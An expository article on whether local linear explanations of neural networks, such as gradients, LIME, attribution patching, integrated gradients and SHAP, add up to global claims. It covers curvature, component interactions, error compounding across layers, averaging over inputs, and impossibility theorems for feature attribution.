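# When local linear accounts of neural networks support global claims

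## Local linear accounts and the four ways they must add up

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, whose values are set by training on data. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what such networks learn and why they behave as they do, often study a network by replacing it with something simpler near one input or internal state. The replacement is usually a linear map, in which each quantity contributes to the output in fixed proportion, and it is called a local linear account. It takes little computation, is easy to read, and can be very accurate close to the chosen point. Whether many such accounts together support a reliable claim about the whole network depends on what one tries to add up.

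### What a network computes

Much of the recent work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

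Layers consist of attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a bank of artificial neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads within a layer work in parallel and that their outputs add, so a researcher can alter one head without changing the others in that layer. A component is any part that one can alter separately, and its activations are the numbers it produces on a given input. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the model's prediction of the next token.

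The residual stream is a sum of the layers' contributions, and Elhage and colleagues credit it with "a deeply linear structure". *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the stream is linear only in those contributions, each of which is a nonlinear function of what came before it. Adding a vector at layer 10 changes the inputs and outputs of layers 11 to 20, so the stream at layer 20 does not just shift by that vector. The architecture therefore does not guarantee that a method that assumes linearity will work. This objection seems right, although the same note acknowledges that additive changes to the stream work surprisingly well in some experiments, perhaps because such functions are easy to learn in training.

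### Replacing a curve with its tangent

For a function of one number, the gradient at a point is the slope of the curve there, and the tangent is the straight line through that point with that slope. To replace the function with its tangent is to assume that the slope never changes. With several input numbers, the gradient lists one slope for each. With several outputs as well, the slopes fill a table, the Jacobian, which has a row for every output and a column for every input. If J is the Jacobian of f at a, the local linear account reads

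f(a + d) ≈ f(a) + J d

where d is the change one makes to a.

The rectified linear unit, a common type of neuron, shows why this works for small changes. It outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive, so its slope is 0 on one side of zero and 1 on the other. A tiny change almost never carries the input across zero, so the neuron behaves as a fixed multiplier, but a large change can cross zero and alter the slope. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* makes a similar point about networks in general: a Jacobian measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, too small for the nonlinear parts of the network to react.

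### Common kinds of local linear account

The simplest account is the gradient. For an image classifier, a researcher can compute the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel and display it as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels whose change would most affect the output. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. A linear model does not have this problem because it uses the same weights for every input.

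A local surrogate is a simple model, usually linear, fitted to a complex model's outputs around one input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME, which uses only the complex model's inputs and outputs. LIME deletes random subsets of the words in a text (or patches of an image), runs the complex model on each altered version, and fits a linear model to the outputs. Versions close to the original count for more in the fit, and a cap on the number of words with nonzero weight keeps the explanation short.

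Attribution patching examines a model's internal activations. It approximates activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one prompt, replaces a single activation with its value from another prompt, and measures how much the output changes. The two prompts might differ only in whether John or Mary hands over a bag. Each replacement needs its own run of the model. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimates the change by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every replacement. For GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, with one patch for each head at each position, Nanda estimates that this reduces computation roughly 30,000-fold.

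A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes two opposed prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, and subtracts the activations of the second from those of the first. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) averages activations over two balanced sets of instructions, subtracts one mean from the other and rescales the difference, so that a single coefficient sets the strength. Neither method uses a gradient. They are linear in the sense that researchers expect adding the same vector to have much the same effect on other prompts, which depends on the hypothesis that models encode concepts as fixed directions.

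In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build more elaborate accounts called attribution graphs. They train a transcoder, a sparse substitute for the model's MLP layers built from more interpretable units called features. For one prompt, they then fix the attention patterns (which positions each head takes information from) and the scaling factors that normalise the stream. The input to each feature is then exactly a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, and each contribution is an edge in the graph. With these fixed values and error terms, the substitute matches the original model's outputs exactly on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation (the tangent is the simplest case), which agrees with a function near a point and becomes less accurate further away.

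### Global claims and why people want them

A global claim about a model is meant to hold over a whole stated range of inputs. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally defines a global explanation as a simple model that approximates the network well on a task-relevant region of the input space, such as all the inputs on which people intend to use the network. A local explanation only has to approximate the network well within some radius of one input. "Global" is relative to the region, so a claim about every English request to a chatbot can be global without covering requests in French.

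People want such claims because nobody can examine every input in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. Their example shows how evidence about one prediction can lead to evidence about the model. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out texts, but a LIME explanation of one post gave weight to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. A count over the training data made the case against the classifier much stronger. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class.

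The stakes are larger for language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that developers keep building more powerful systems without fully understanding how they will behave in unfamiliar situations. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the most ambitious claim one might hope to make is that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. The paper judges that mathematically proving anything like this for large general systems was well beyond the field's abilities at the time.

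Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, are optimistic that local accounts can be combined into a global one. They assume that a classifier's decision boundary is simple near most data points, that similar points have similar explanations, and that one can merge similar explanations step by step into a global explanation. They argue that a model which broke these assumptions everywhere would probably be overfitted, meaning it had memorised its training data and would do badly on new cases. This makes the assumptions plausible for good classifiers but doesn't establish them for any particular one.

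Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If replacing the activations at some layer changes how often a model refuses requests, they accept that this intervention changes refusals under the tested conditions, but not that the layer holds *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will persist under new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

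### Four senses of adding up

Suppose a researcher computes gradients on one refused request and concludes that deleting two attention heads would stop the model from refusing any request in English. This inference requires local effects to add up in four senses. They must add up over distance, because a gradient describes tiny changes and deleting a head is a large one. They must add up over components, because the gradient gives each head's effect separately. They must add up over depth, because the effect passes through all the later layers, which the researcher may have approximated one by one. Finally, they must add up over inputs, because the conclusion covers all English requests but is based on a single example.

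**Distance.** If f(a) = a² and a moves from 1 to 3, the tangent at 1 has slope 2 and predicts a change of 2 × 2 = 4. The true change is 9 − 1 = 8. If the move is divided into twenty steps of 0.1, the tangent predicts a change of 0.2 for every step. The true change is 0.21 in the first step and 0.59 in the last, from 2.9 to 3, so a test with small changes near 1 would make the account look excellent. Nanda reports the same pattern for attribution patching, which is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream.

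**Components.** Let f = a₁ + a₂ + 2a₁a₂ and start from (0,0). Raising either a₁ or a₂ alone to 1 changes f by 1, exactly as the gradient predicts. Raising both to 1 changes f by 4, though the separate effects sum to 2. The remaining 2 is the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. Experiments that change only one component at a time from this starting point cannot detect it. Products like a₁a₂ are common in transformers, since an attention head computes its attention scores by multiplying a vector computed from the current position with one computed from an earlier position. Nanda accordingly calls attribution patching badly suited to studying how several components work together.

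**Depth.** Errors can compound when each layer is replaced with its own linear map and the maps are chained together. If each of 20 maps overstates the effect passing through it by 5%, the final estimate is too large by a factor of 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65, an error of 165%. This is a worst case, in which all the errors push the same way. If ten maps overstated the effect by 5% and ten understated it by 5%, the result would be off by less than 3%. Real errors can still build up with depth. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both their substitute model and the original. The substitute predicted the effects reasonably well a few layers later but much worse many layers later, and its predictions of size worsened more than its predictions of direction.

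**Inputs.** Let f = s·x, where s is a feature of the context that is equally often +1 and −1. Roughly, x might be how favourable an adjective is, and s whether the sentence negates it. On any one input, the slope with respect to x is s, and it gives the exact change in f however far x moves. The average slope over all inputs is 0. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that x has no effect, even though moving x by one unit moves f by one unit, up or down, on every input.

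Averaging is still useful because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes a model's general tendencies with whatever that prompt is about. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages Jacobians over a thousand prompts for this reason. However, averaging also makes effects of opposite sign cancel. The merging that Pedreschi and colleagues propose could avoid this by keeping two rules, one for each value of s, but only if someone has worked out that s separates the cases.

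### Why success in one sense does not carry over

The component example passes the distance test when only one component moves, because with a₂ at 0, f is linear in a₁ and the gradient is correct at any distance. A function can also fail the distance test even though the effects of its components add up exactly. Let f = a₁² + a₂² and move from (1,1) to (3,3). Moving each component alone changes f by 8, and moving both changes it by 16, but the gradient at (1,1) predicts a change of 8 for the joint move, half the actual change.

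Depth is a separate problem from curvature, interactions and dependence on context. Twenty layers that are each perfectly linear and the same on every input have none of these, but 5% errors in the estimated maps will still compound. An account that is exact through every layer on one prompt also establishes nothing about the next prompt. In the s·x example, the local account is exact on every input, but the average is still useless for predicting a particular case.

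If the researcher can change s as well as x in the last example, then s is another component, and the failure over inputs becomes an interaction between s and x. The type of failure therefore depends partly on what the researcher holds fixed. In attribution graphs, researchers deliberately hold attention patterns fixed. An attention head multiplies the information it brings from a position by how strongly it attends there, much as s multiplies x, and fixing the pattern turns that product into a linear term. The term is exact on the prompt being studied but can change on another prompt, where the head may attend to a different position.

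## What calculus says about adding up local effects

Calculus gives the exact size of every error in the toy examples above, and general conditions under which such errors vanish. Most of these conditions concern a whole path or region, so a gradient at one point is not enough to show that they hold.

### Distance: the curvature a tangent leaves out

The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how fast the gradient changes, and Taylor's theorem uses it to correct the tangent:

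f(a + d) = f(a) + ∇f(a)·d + ½ dᵀHd + R

Here ∇f(a)·d is the tangent's prediction, ½ dᵀHd corrects for curvature in the direction of the change, and R is the remainder. For f = a², the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the correction for the move from 1 to 3 is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. Adding this to the tangent's prediction of 4 gives the true change of 8. R is zero because H is constant.

If H varies, R depends on how quickly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) assumes that H changes by at most L₃ times the distance travelled. A fraction t of the way along d, H has changed by at most L₃t‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the length of d. By Taylor's theorem, R is at most the integral of this bound times (1 − t)‖d‖² over t from 0 to 1. That integral is L₃‖d‖³/6, because t(1 − t) integrates to 1/6. Halving d cuts the curvature term to a quarter and the bound on R to an eighth.

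Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ for attention heads by probing the Hessian at three points along each change. The resulting bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Google's Gemma-2-2B. It can fail because probing only three points can underestimate L₃.

The theorem also requires a smooth function, which rules out ReLU neurons. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivatives of every order are 0, so they don't reveal the kink at x = 1, yet moving back to x = 0 changes f by 1.

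### Adding up gradients along a path

One remedy is to recompute the gradient along the way. If a moves from 1 to 3 in twenty steps of 0.1, and each step uses the slope at its starting point, the predicted changes in f = a² sum to 7.8. With K equal steps, the error is 4/K. Zhang and Wang also add the curvature correction at every step, which lowers their error bound to L₃‖d‖³/(6K²).

With infinitely many steps the sum is exact. For a straight line from x′ to x,

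f(x) − f(x′) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x′ + t(x − x′))·(x − x′) dt

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along the line. For f = a², the slope at 1 + 2t is 2 + 4t. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 4 + 8t, and integrating that from t = 0 to t = 1 gives 4 + 4 = 8, which is f(3) − f(1). Local effects therefore always add up to the total change if one integrates them along the entire path.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, divides this integral among the inputs. Input i's share is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the average partial derivative of f with respect to xᵢ along the line. The starting point x′, called the baseline, might be a black image. The shares sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the kinked example, the slope is 1 on half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the other half, so x's share is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change. In practice,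 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that such methods may still be undefined for networks with ReLU or max functions, because these functions have kinks. For example, the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1) runs entirely along the kink of max(x₁, x₂), so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on it.

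The choice of path changes each component's share of the total but not the total itself. Take f = a₁ + a₂ + 2a₁a₂ again, moving from (0,0) to (1,1). The slope with respect to a₁ is 1 + 2a₂, which averages 2 along the straight line, so each component receives 2. If a₁ moves first, its slope is 1 throughout and it receives 1, then a₂ moves with a slope of 3 and receives 3.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal shares to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep completeness but may lose this symmetry. Averaging over several paths can also preserve the symmetry, as *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) points out. When the inputs to min(x₁, x₂) change from (0,0) to (1,3), integrated gradients, which follows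 the straight line, assigns the whole change in output to x₁, while averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

The baseline matters as much. For f = a² at a = 3, a baseline of 1 gives an attribution of 8 and a baseline of −3 gives 0, although the slope at 3 is 6. According to *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020), a baseline of zero gives inputs near zero almost no attribution, whatever their role, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is tiny. Sarpong and Commey survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) and conclude that all of them make assumptions, and that researchers should report the baseline and path with the result.

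Completeness also does not imply additivity. Along the straight line, integrated gradients assigns 2 to each of a₁ and a₂, but moving either alone changes f by only 1. The method divides up the effect of one particular joint change, and the resulting shares do not predict the effects of separate changes.

### Components: cross terms

To compare joint and separate changes, split d into parts d₁, …, dₙ, one for each component, and split H into matching blocks. The block Hᵢⱼ describes how the gradient for component i changes as component j moves. Changing component i alone involves only the diagonal block Hᵢᵢ. Subtracting the single effects from the joint effect leaves the off-diagonal blocks:

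joint effect = sum of single effects + Σᵢ<ⱼ dᵢᵀHᵢⱼdⱼ + R′

where R′ collects the higher-order terms. In f = a₁ + a₂ + 2a₁a₂, H₁₂ is 2, so raising both components from 0 to 1 gives a cross term of 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, which is the whole interaction. In f = a₁² + a₂², H₁₂ is 0 and the effects add exactly. The gradient's shortfall of 8 in the move from (1,1) to (3,3) comes from the diagonal, which contributes ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 for each component.

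The effects of changing two components can fail to add even when the mixed derivative H₁₂ = ∂²f/∂a₁∂a₂ is zero at the starting point. For f = a₁²a₂², H₁₂ = 4a₁a₂ is zero at (0,0). Raising either component alone to 1 has no effect, but raising both changes f by 1. When f is smooth and the components are single numbers, the interaction equals the integral of H₁₂ over the rectangle between the start and the end. Effects therefore add for every change within a rectangular region exactly when H₁₂ is zero throughout the region, in which case f is a function of a₁ plus a function of a₂ there.

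The mixed-derivative test also misses kinks. The mixed derivative of min(x₁, x₂) is zero everywhere off the line x₁ = x₂. But starting from (0,0), raising both inputs to 1 increases the function by 1, while raising only one of them doesn't change it.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. According to Zhang and Wang, measuring the cross terms among n components takes on the order of n² Hessian-vector products, each of which needs an additional backward pass. Their correction leaves these terms out, so their error guarantee covers the sum of the separate effects, not the effect of changing all the components at once. Even measuring every pair could miss interactions among three or more components. For example, if a₁, a₂ and a₃ all start at zero, changing any one or two of them leaves the product a₁a₂a₃ at zero, but raising all three to 1 raises the product to 1.

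### Depth: how layer errors multiply

For a network with L layers, the chain rule gives the Jacobian of the whole as the product of the layers' Jacobians:

J = J_L ⋯ J₂J₁

Multiplying the layers' Jacobians gives the network's exact local derivative if they all come from the same forward pass, and backpropagation computes gradients this way. Errors enter when researchers replace the true Jacobians with fitted maps, or hold the true Jacobians fixed during a large change.

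Suppose the fitted map for layer l is J_l + E_l. Let ‖J_l‖ be the largest factor by which J_l stretches any vector, and suppose that ‖E_l‖ is at most ε‖J_l‖. Multiplying out the fitted maps gives the true product plus terms that each contain at least one E_l. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so

size of the error ≤ [(1 + ε)ᴸ − 1] × ‖J_L‖ ⋯ ‖J₁‖

With ε = 0.05 and L = 20, the bracket is 1.65, which is the 165% error from the earlier example. Twenty errors of 5% add up to only 100%, and the rest comes from compounding.

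The bound covers the worst case, but it can make an account look better than it is, because the true product may be far smaller than the product of the norms. Suppose one layer's output changes only along a direction that doesn't affect the next layer's output. The true combined effect is zero, but a small error in the direction of either fitted map makes the estimated effect nonzero, so the relative error is infinite.

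For large changes, the error builds up differently. Let dₗ be the true change entering layer l. The layer turns it into Jₗdₗ + rₗ, where rₗ is the part that curvature adds. A chain of fixed maps omits every rₗ. To first order in these omissions, the final error is the sum of the rₗ terms, each multiplied by the Jacobians of all later layers. An omission in the first of twenty layers is about 6.1 times as large at the output if each later layer stretches it by 10%, and about 14% of its original size if each shrinks it by 10%.

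*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes such growth with finite-time Lyapunov exponents, a tool from dynamical systems theory. The exponent is the logarithm of the total stretch, divided by the number of layers, so a positive exponent means small disturbances grow. Zhang and Wang decline to state an error bound for a whole transformer because these factors can multiply with depth.

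Replacing each derivative with the ratio of two finite changes does not generally avoid the problem, because, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, the chain rule does not hold for such ratios in general. In a chain of single numbers the intermediate changes would cancel, so the difficulty arises when a layer has several inputs and its change has to be divided among them. The division can then differ between two versions of a network that compute exactly the same function but are written differently.

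### Inputs: what an average Jacobian loses

Averaging each layer separately adds a further error to the cancellation in f = s·x, where s is equally often +1 and −1. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by A and the next multiplies by B, where both numbers depend on the context. Then

average of BA = (average of B) × (average of A) + Cov(B, A)

Suppose two layers multiply their inputs by A and B, and both A and B equal s, which is 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. Together the layers multiply every input x by s² = 1, so x passes through unchanged. But the average of each layer is 0, so the product of the averages is also 0, as if nothing got through. The difference between the average product and the product of the averages is the covariance of A and B, which is 1 here. For matrices, each entry of the product is a sum of scalar products, each with its own covariance. These covariances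 are zero if the two layers' maps are uncorrelated across inputs, which is unlikely when both layers respond to the same feature of the context.

The Jacobian lens, which reads a model's internal states through an average Jacobian, avoids this error by computing each Jacobian through all the layers before averaging. But Ostrow and colleagues stress that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians in it. For example, if the Jacobian leaves a plane unchanged in one context and rotates it by 90 degrees in another, both maps preserve lengths, but their average shrinks every vector in the plane to about 71% of its length.

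They measure this loss with context coherence, which is the length of the average response to a direction divided by the average length of the responses. It is 0.71 in the rotation example and 0 for s·x. A coherence of 1 means all the responses point the same way, but they may still differ in size. For example, slopes of 1 and 3 have a coherence of 1, but their average of 2 is wrong for both inputs.

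### Stein's identity: when the average gradient is the best linear fit

In one important case, averaging local slopes does produce the best global linear account. Let a be Gaussian (normally distributed) with mean μ and variance σ², and let p be its density. Integration by parts turns the average of f′ into minus the average of f·p′/p, as long as f·p fades to zero at infinity. For a Gaussian, p′/p = −(a − μ)/σ², so

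average of f′(a) = Cov(f(a), a)/σ²

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares regression line. With several inputs, the average gradient equals Σ⁻¹Cov(a, f(a)) by Stein's identity, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at points sampled around an input. C-LIME, a simplified version of LIME for continuous inputs, fits a linear model to the outputs at such points. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that the two methods give the same explanation in expectation if they sample from the same Gaussian distribution. *Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation* (Raanes, Stordal and Lorentzen, 2023) emphasises that regression estimates the average gradient, not the gradient at a point, which amounts to blurring the function before differentiating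 it. Researchers using SmoothGrad or C-LIME can choose to sample from a Gaussian, but whether the activations a model produces on real text are Gaussian has to be tested.

Even the best-fitting line can fit poorly. For f = a², the average slope and the regression slope are both 2μ, and the line leaves a fraction σ²/(2μ² + σ²) of the variance unexplained. With μ = 1, that fraction is 0.5% when σ = 0.1 and 82% when σ = 3.

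Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, applied Stein's identity to a small ReLU network that classified handwritten digits, modelling the images as a mixture of Gaussians. The error of the best linear fit started to climb steeply between training steps 500 and 1,000 and kept climbing until about step 4,000, while the error of a quadratic fit barely changed. At the end of training, quadratic fits explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs, so much of what a linear account missed in this network was second-order curvature and pairwise interaction.

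When the inputs are not Gaussian, the identity fails for at least some smooth functions (*Statistical Inference for Linear Functionals of Online SGD in High-dimensional Linear Regression*, 2023). A generalised version replaces (a − μ)/σ² with −p′/p. Its conditions include a positive, differentiable density p that goes to zero at infinity (*High-dimensional Varying Index Coefficient Models via Stein's Identity*, 2018). This version still gives the average gradient, but the average gradient need not equal the regression slope.

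Suppose f(a) = a³, with the input a spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average slope of f is 1, but the regression slope is 0.6. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, explains such differences with a 1996 theorem by Yitzhaki. With a single input, the regression slope is always a weighted average of the local slopes, with the most weight at the mean and none at the ends of the range. The regression slope is lower in this example because a³ is steepest at the ends. With several inputs, Kunievsky shows that a regression coefficient is still a weighted average of local slopes if the expected value of its input, given the other inputs, is a linear function of them. Otherwise a bias term can appear.

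Using the average gradient as a global linear map therefore involves two errors, which *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) separates. They are the curvature that no line can reproduce and the gap between the average gradient and the regression slope. In the cubic example, the best line has a mean squared error of 0.023, and a line with the average slope has 0.076. The paper adds the squared gap to the curvature error, which is correct only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance. In general, one must weight the gap by the inputs' covariance, which here adds 0.4² × ⅓ = 0.053.

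In the language model Qwen3-8B, they found that both errors shrink towards the output layer. Ostrow and colleagues object to the Gaussian argument because transformer activations have heavy tails, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Their objection undermines the general claim that the average Jacobian is the best linear fit, but it does not affect Yan and colleagues' formula for the gap, which does not assume Gaussian inputs. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) also prove, in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, that a model's outputs on its data do not determine its average Jacobian, because the Jacobian also depends on how the model would respond to activations that never occur.

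### The conditions and how to check them

| Effects add up over | Condition | What one would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The gradient along the direction of change stays nearly constant over the whole change | Gradients or Hessians at several points on the path, including any kinks between them |
| Components | Mixed derivatives are zero throughout the region, and no kink couples the components | Joint and single effects for pairs and larger groups, from several starting points |
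| Depth | Each layer's map is accurate, and later layers do not amplify its errors | The error of each map, and how far the layers above it stretch that error |
| Inputs | Jacobians are nearly the same across the stated range of inputs | The coherence and spread of end-to-end Jacobians on a sample from that range |

The researcher who hopes to stop a model from refusing requests by deleting two heads could start by deleting each head alone on the original prompt. If the results differ from the gradient estimates, the gradient changed over the distance of the deletion. Zhang and Wang's reliability score, the size of the curvature term relative to the gradient estimate, is meant to predict this without the deletion. If the single deletions match their estimates but deleting both heads does not give the sum of the two effects, the heads interact. If the researcher chained fitted layer maps,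 comparing the result with the gradient from backpropagation would expose errors that built up across layers. These tests all use one prompt, so the claim about every English request needs the same measurements on a sample of English requests, including the kinds on which the two heads might behave differently.

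## Theorems on what feature attributions reveal about a model

The conditions in the table above concern gradients and interactions throughout a region. Feature attributions usually provide far less information, often just one score per input feature for a single input. Several theorems establish what we can conclude from such scores about the model's behaviour at other inputs.

### Completeness and linearity

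The best-known negative result covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from a baseline input, switches the features to their actual values one at a time in some order, and records how much the output changes with each switch. A feature's score is the average change from switching it, taken over all orders and many baseline inputs, often drawn from the training data.

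In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues consider every method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** As with integrated gradients, the scores sum to the change in output, here f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline inputs.
- **Linearity.** If f is a sum of one-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then feature j gets the score that fⱼ would get on its own.

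For such a sum, the two properties determine every score:

score of feature j = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline inputs

The score compares two output levels, and the slope at x doesn't enter into it.

The functions f(t) = |t| and g(t) = 2 − |t| both equal 1 at the input x = 1 and at a single baseline of −1, so every complete method gives both a score of 0. But near x = 1, f has slope 1 and g has slope −1. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show that the output is insensitive to the feature, or which way the output would move if the feature increased slightly.

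The score can also change while the function near x stays the same. If f equals −4 at the baseline instead of 1, the score at x = 1 rises from 0 to 5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any behaviour near x and any score, some function has both. They construct it by keeping the desired behaviour near x and adding a linear piece further away, with its slope chosen so that the baseline average gives the desired score.

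### The impossibility theorem

They turn this construction into a theorem about hypothesis tests. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls with feature j within a distance δ of x. The null hypothesis is that the model follows one particular rising curve there, and the alternative is that it follows a particular falling one. The user sees only the attribution scores and rejects the null with a probability that depends on them. Specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null among all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting the null among all models for which the alternative is true.

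A user who ignores the scores and rejects with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

In the worst case, then, the scores are no better than random guessing. If the user rejects with probability r on seeing a score of 0, the pair above limits specificity to at most 1 − r (because of f) and sensitivity to at most r (because of g).

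The theorem requires the baseline distribution to put some probability outside the neighbourhood of x, which it does if even one training example lies outside. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near x with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for them SHAP and integrated gradients give the right answer.

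The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is not complete and does distinguish f from g. Bilodeau and colleagues also state that the gradient can always detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature in a small enough neighbourhood. But in their proof the size of that neighbourhood depends on the model, and no single size works for every differentiable function, because a function can be flat at x and rise steeply just beyond it.

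In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs that was possible given only the prediction at x. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even when the size of the gradient is bounded, but they become informative when the rate at which the gradient changes is also bounded. For example, if the gradient changes by at most 1 per unit of distance and the slope at x is 0.5, a move of 0.1 must change the output by between 0.045 and 0.055.

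### Average cases and experiments

A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how often the score and the slope have different signs in a simple family of functions, f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard Gaussian. If n = 2 and the baseline inputs have a mean of 0 and a mean square of ½, the score is a/2 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs then differ when a is between 0.5 and 2, which happens 28.6% of the time. They conclude that the signs differ at least a quarter of the time in this family.

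The calculation assumes the baseline has a mean of 0, but the proposition omits this condition and is false without it. With n = 2 and a single baseline input of 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2% of models. This baseline is so close to x that the score almost measures the slope, so the failure depends largely on the distance between the baseline and x.

Their experiments used five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and computed attributions on 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and asked two questions:

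- Does raising the feature give a higher average output than lowering it?
- Does the output vary more than it does for 80% of comparable perturbations?

SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images. The image result is weaker evidence against attribution maps than it may seem, because each test covered a single pixel and people usually read these maps by region.

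For a well-defined question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 per unit of a feature, and the question is whether it changes by at least 0.01 anywhere within 0.05 of x in one direction. If it does, it must differ from its value at x over at least a fifth of that interval. Eleven random queries in the interval would then detect a change with a probability above 90%, and would never detect one in a model that ignores the feature. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten features. The impossibility theorem for SHAP and integrated gradients still holds for models that obey the bound on the rate of change.

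### Additive models: many scores can trace a curve

The counterexamples are sums of one-feature functions, which statisticians call generalised additive models. Yet SHAP has its strongest guarantee for these models. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves that SHAP recovers each one-feature function up to a constant. For the usual version of SHAP, which fills in the other features from the baseline data regardless of the values held fixed, this result holds even if the features are correlated. For a version that conditions on the fixed values, the result requires independent features.

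The two results are compatible because a score at one input gives only one point on the curve. For f(t) = |t| with the baseline at −1, the scores at x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. For 2 − |t| they are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Both functions score 0 at x = 1, so it takes the other scores to show that the first is rising and the second falling. Bordt and von Luxburg also tested this on an additive model trained on census data. For the feature they plotted, the values from Kernel SHAP, the usual approximation algorithm, lay almost exactly on the model's true curve.

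Interactions break the guarantee because Shapley values divide each interaction's effect evenly among the features involved. In the earlier example f = a₁ + a₂ + 2a₁a₂, moving from (0,0) to (1,1) gives each feature a score of 2, which is its own effect of 1 plus half of the interaction's effect of 2. The additive function 2a₁ + 2a₂ gives the same scores, but raising a₁ alone from 0 to 1 increases this function by 2 and f by only 1. A feature can even score zero while taking part in several interactions whose effects cancel.

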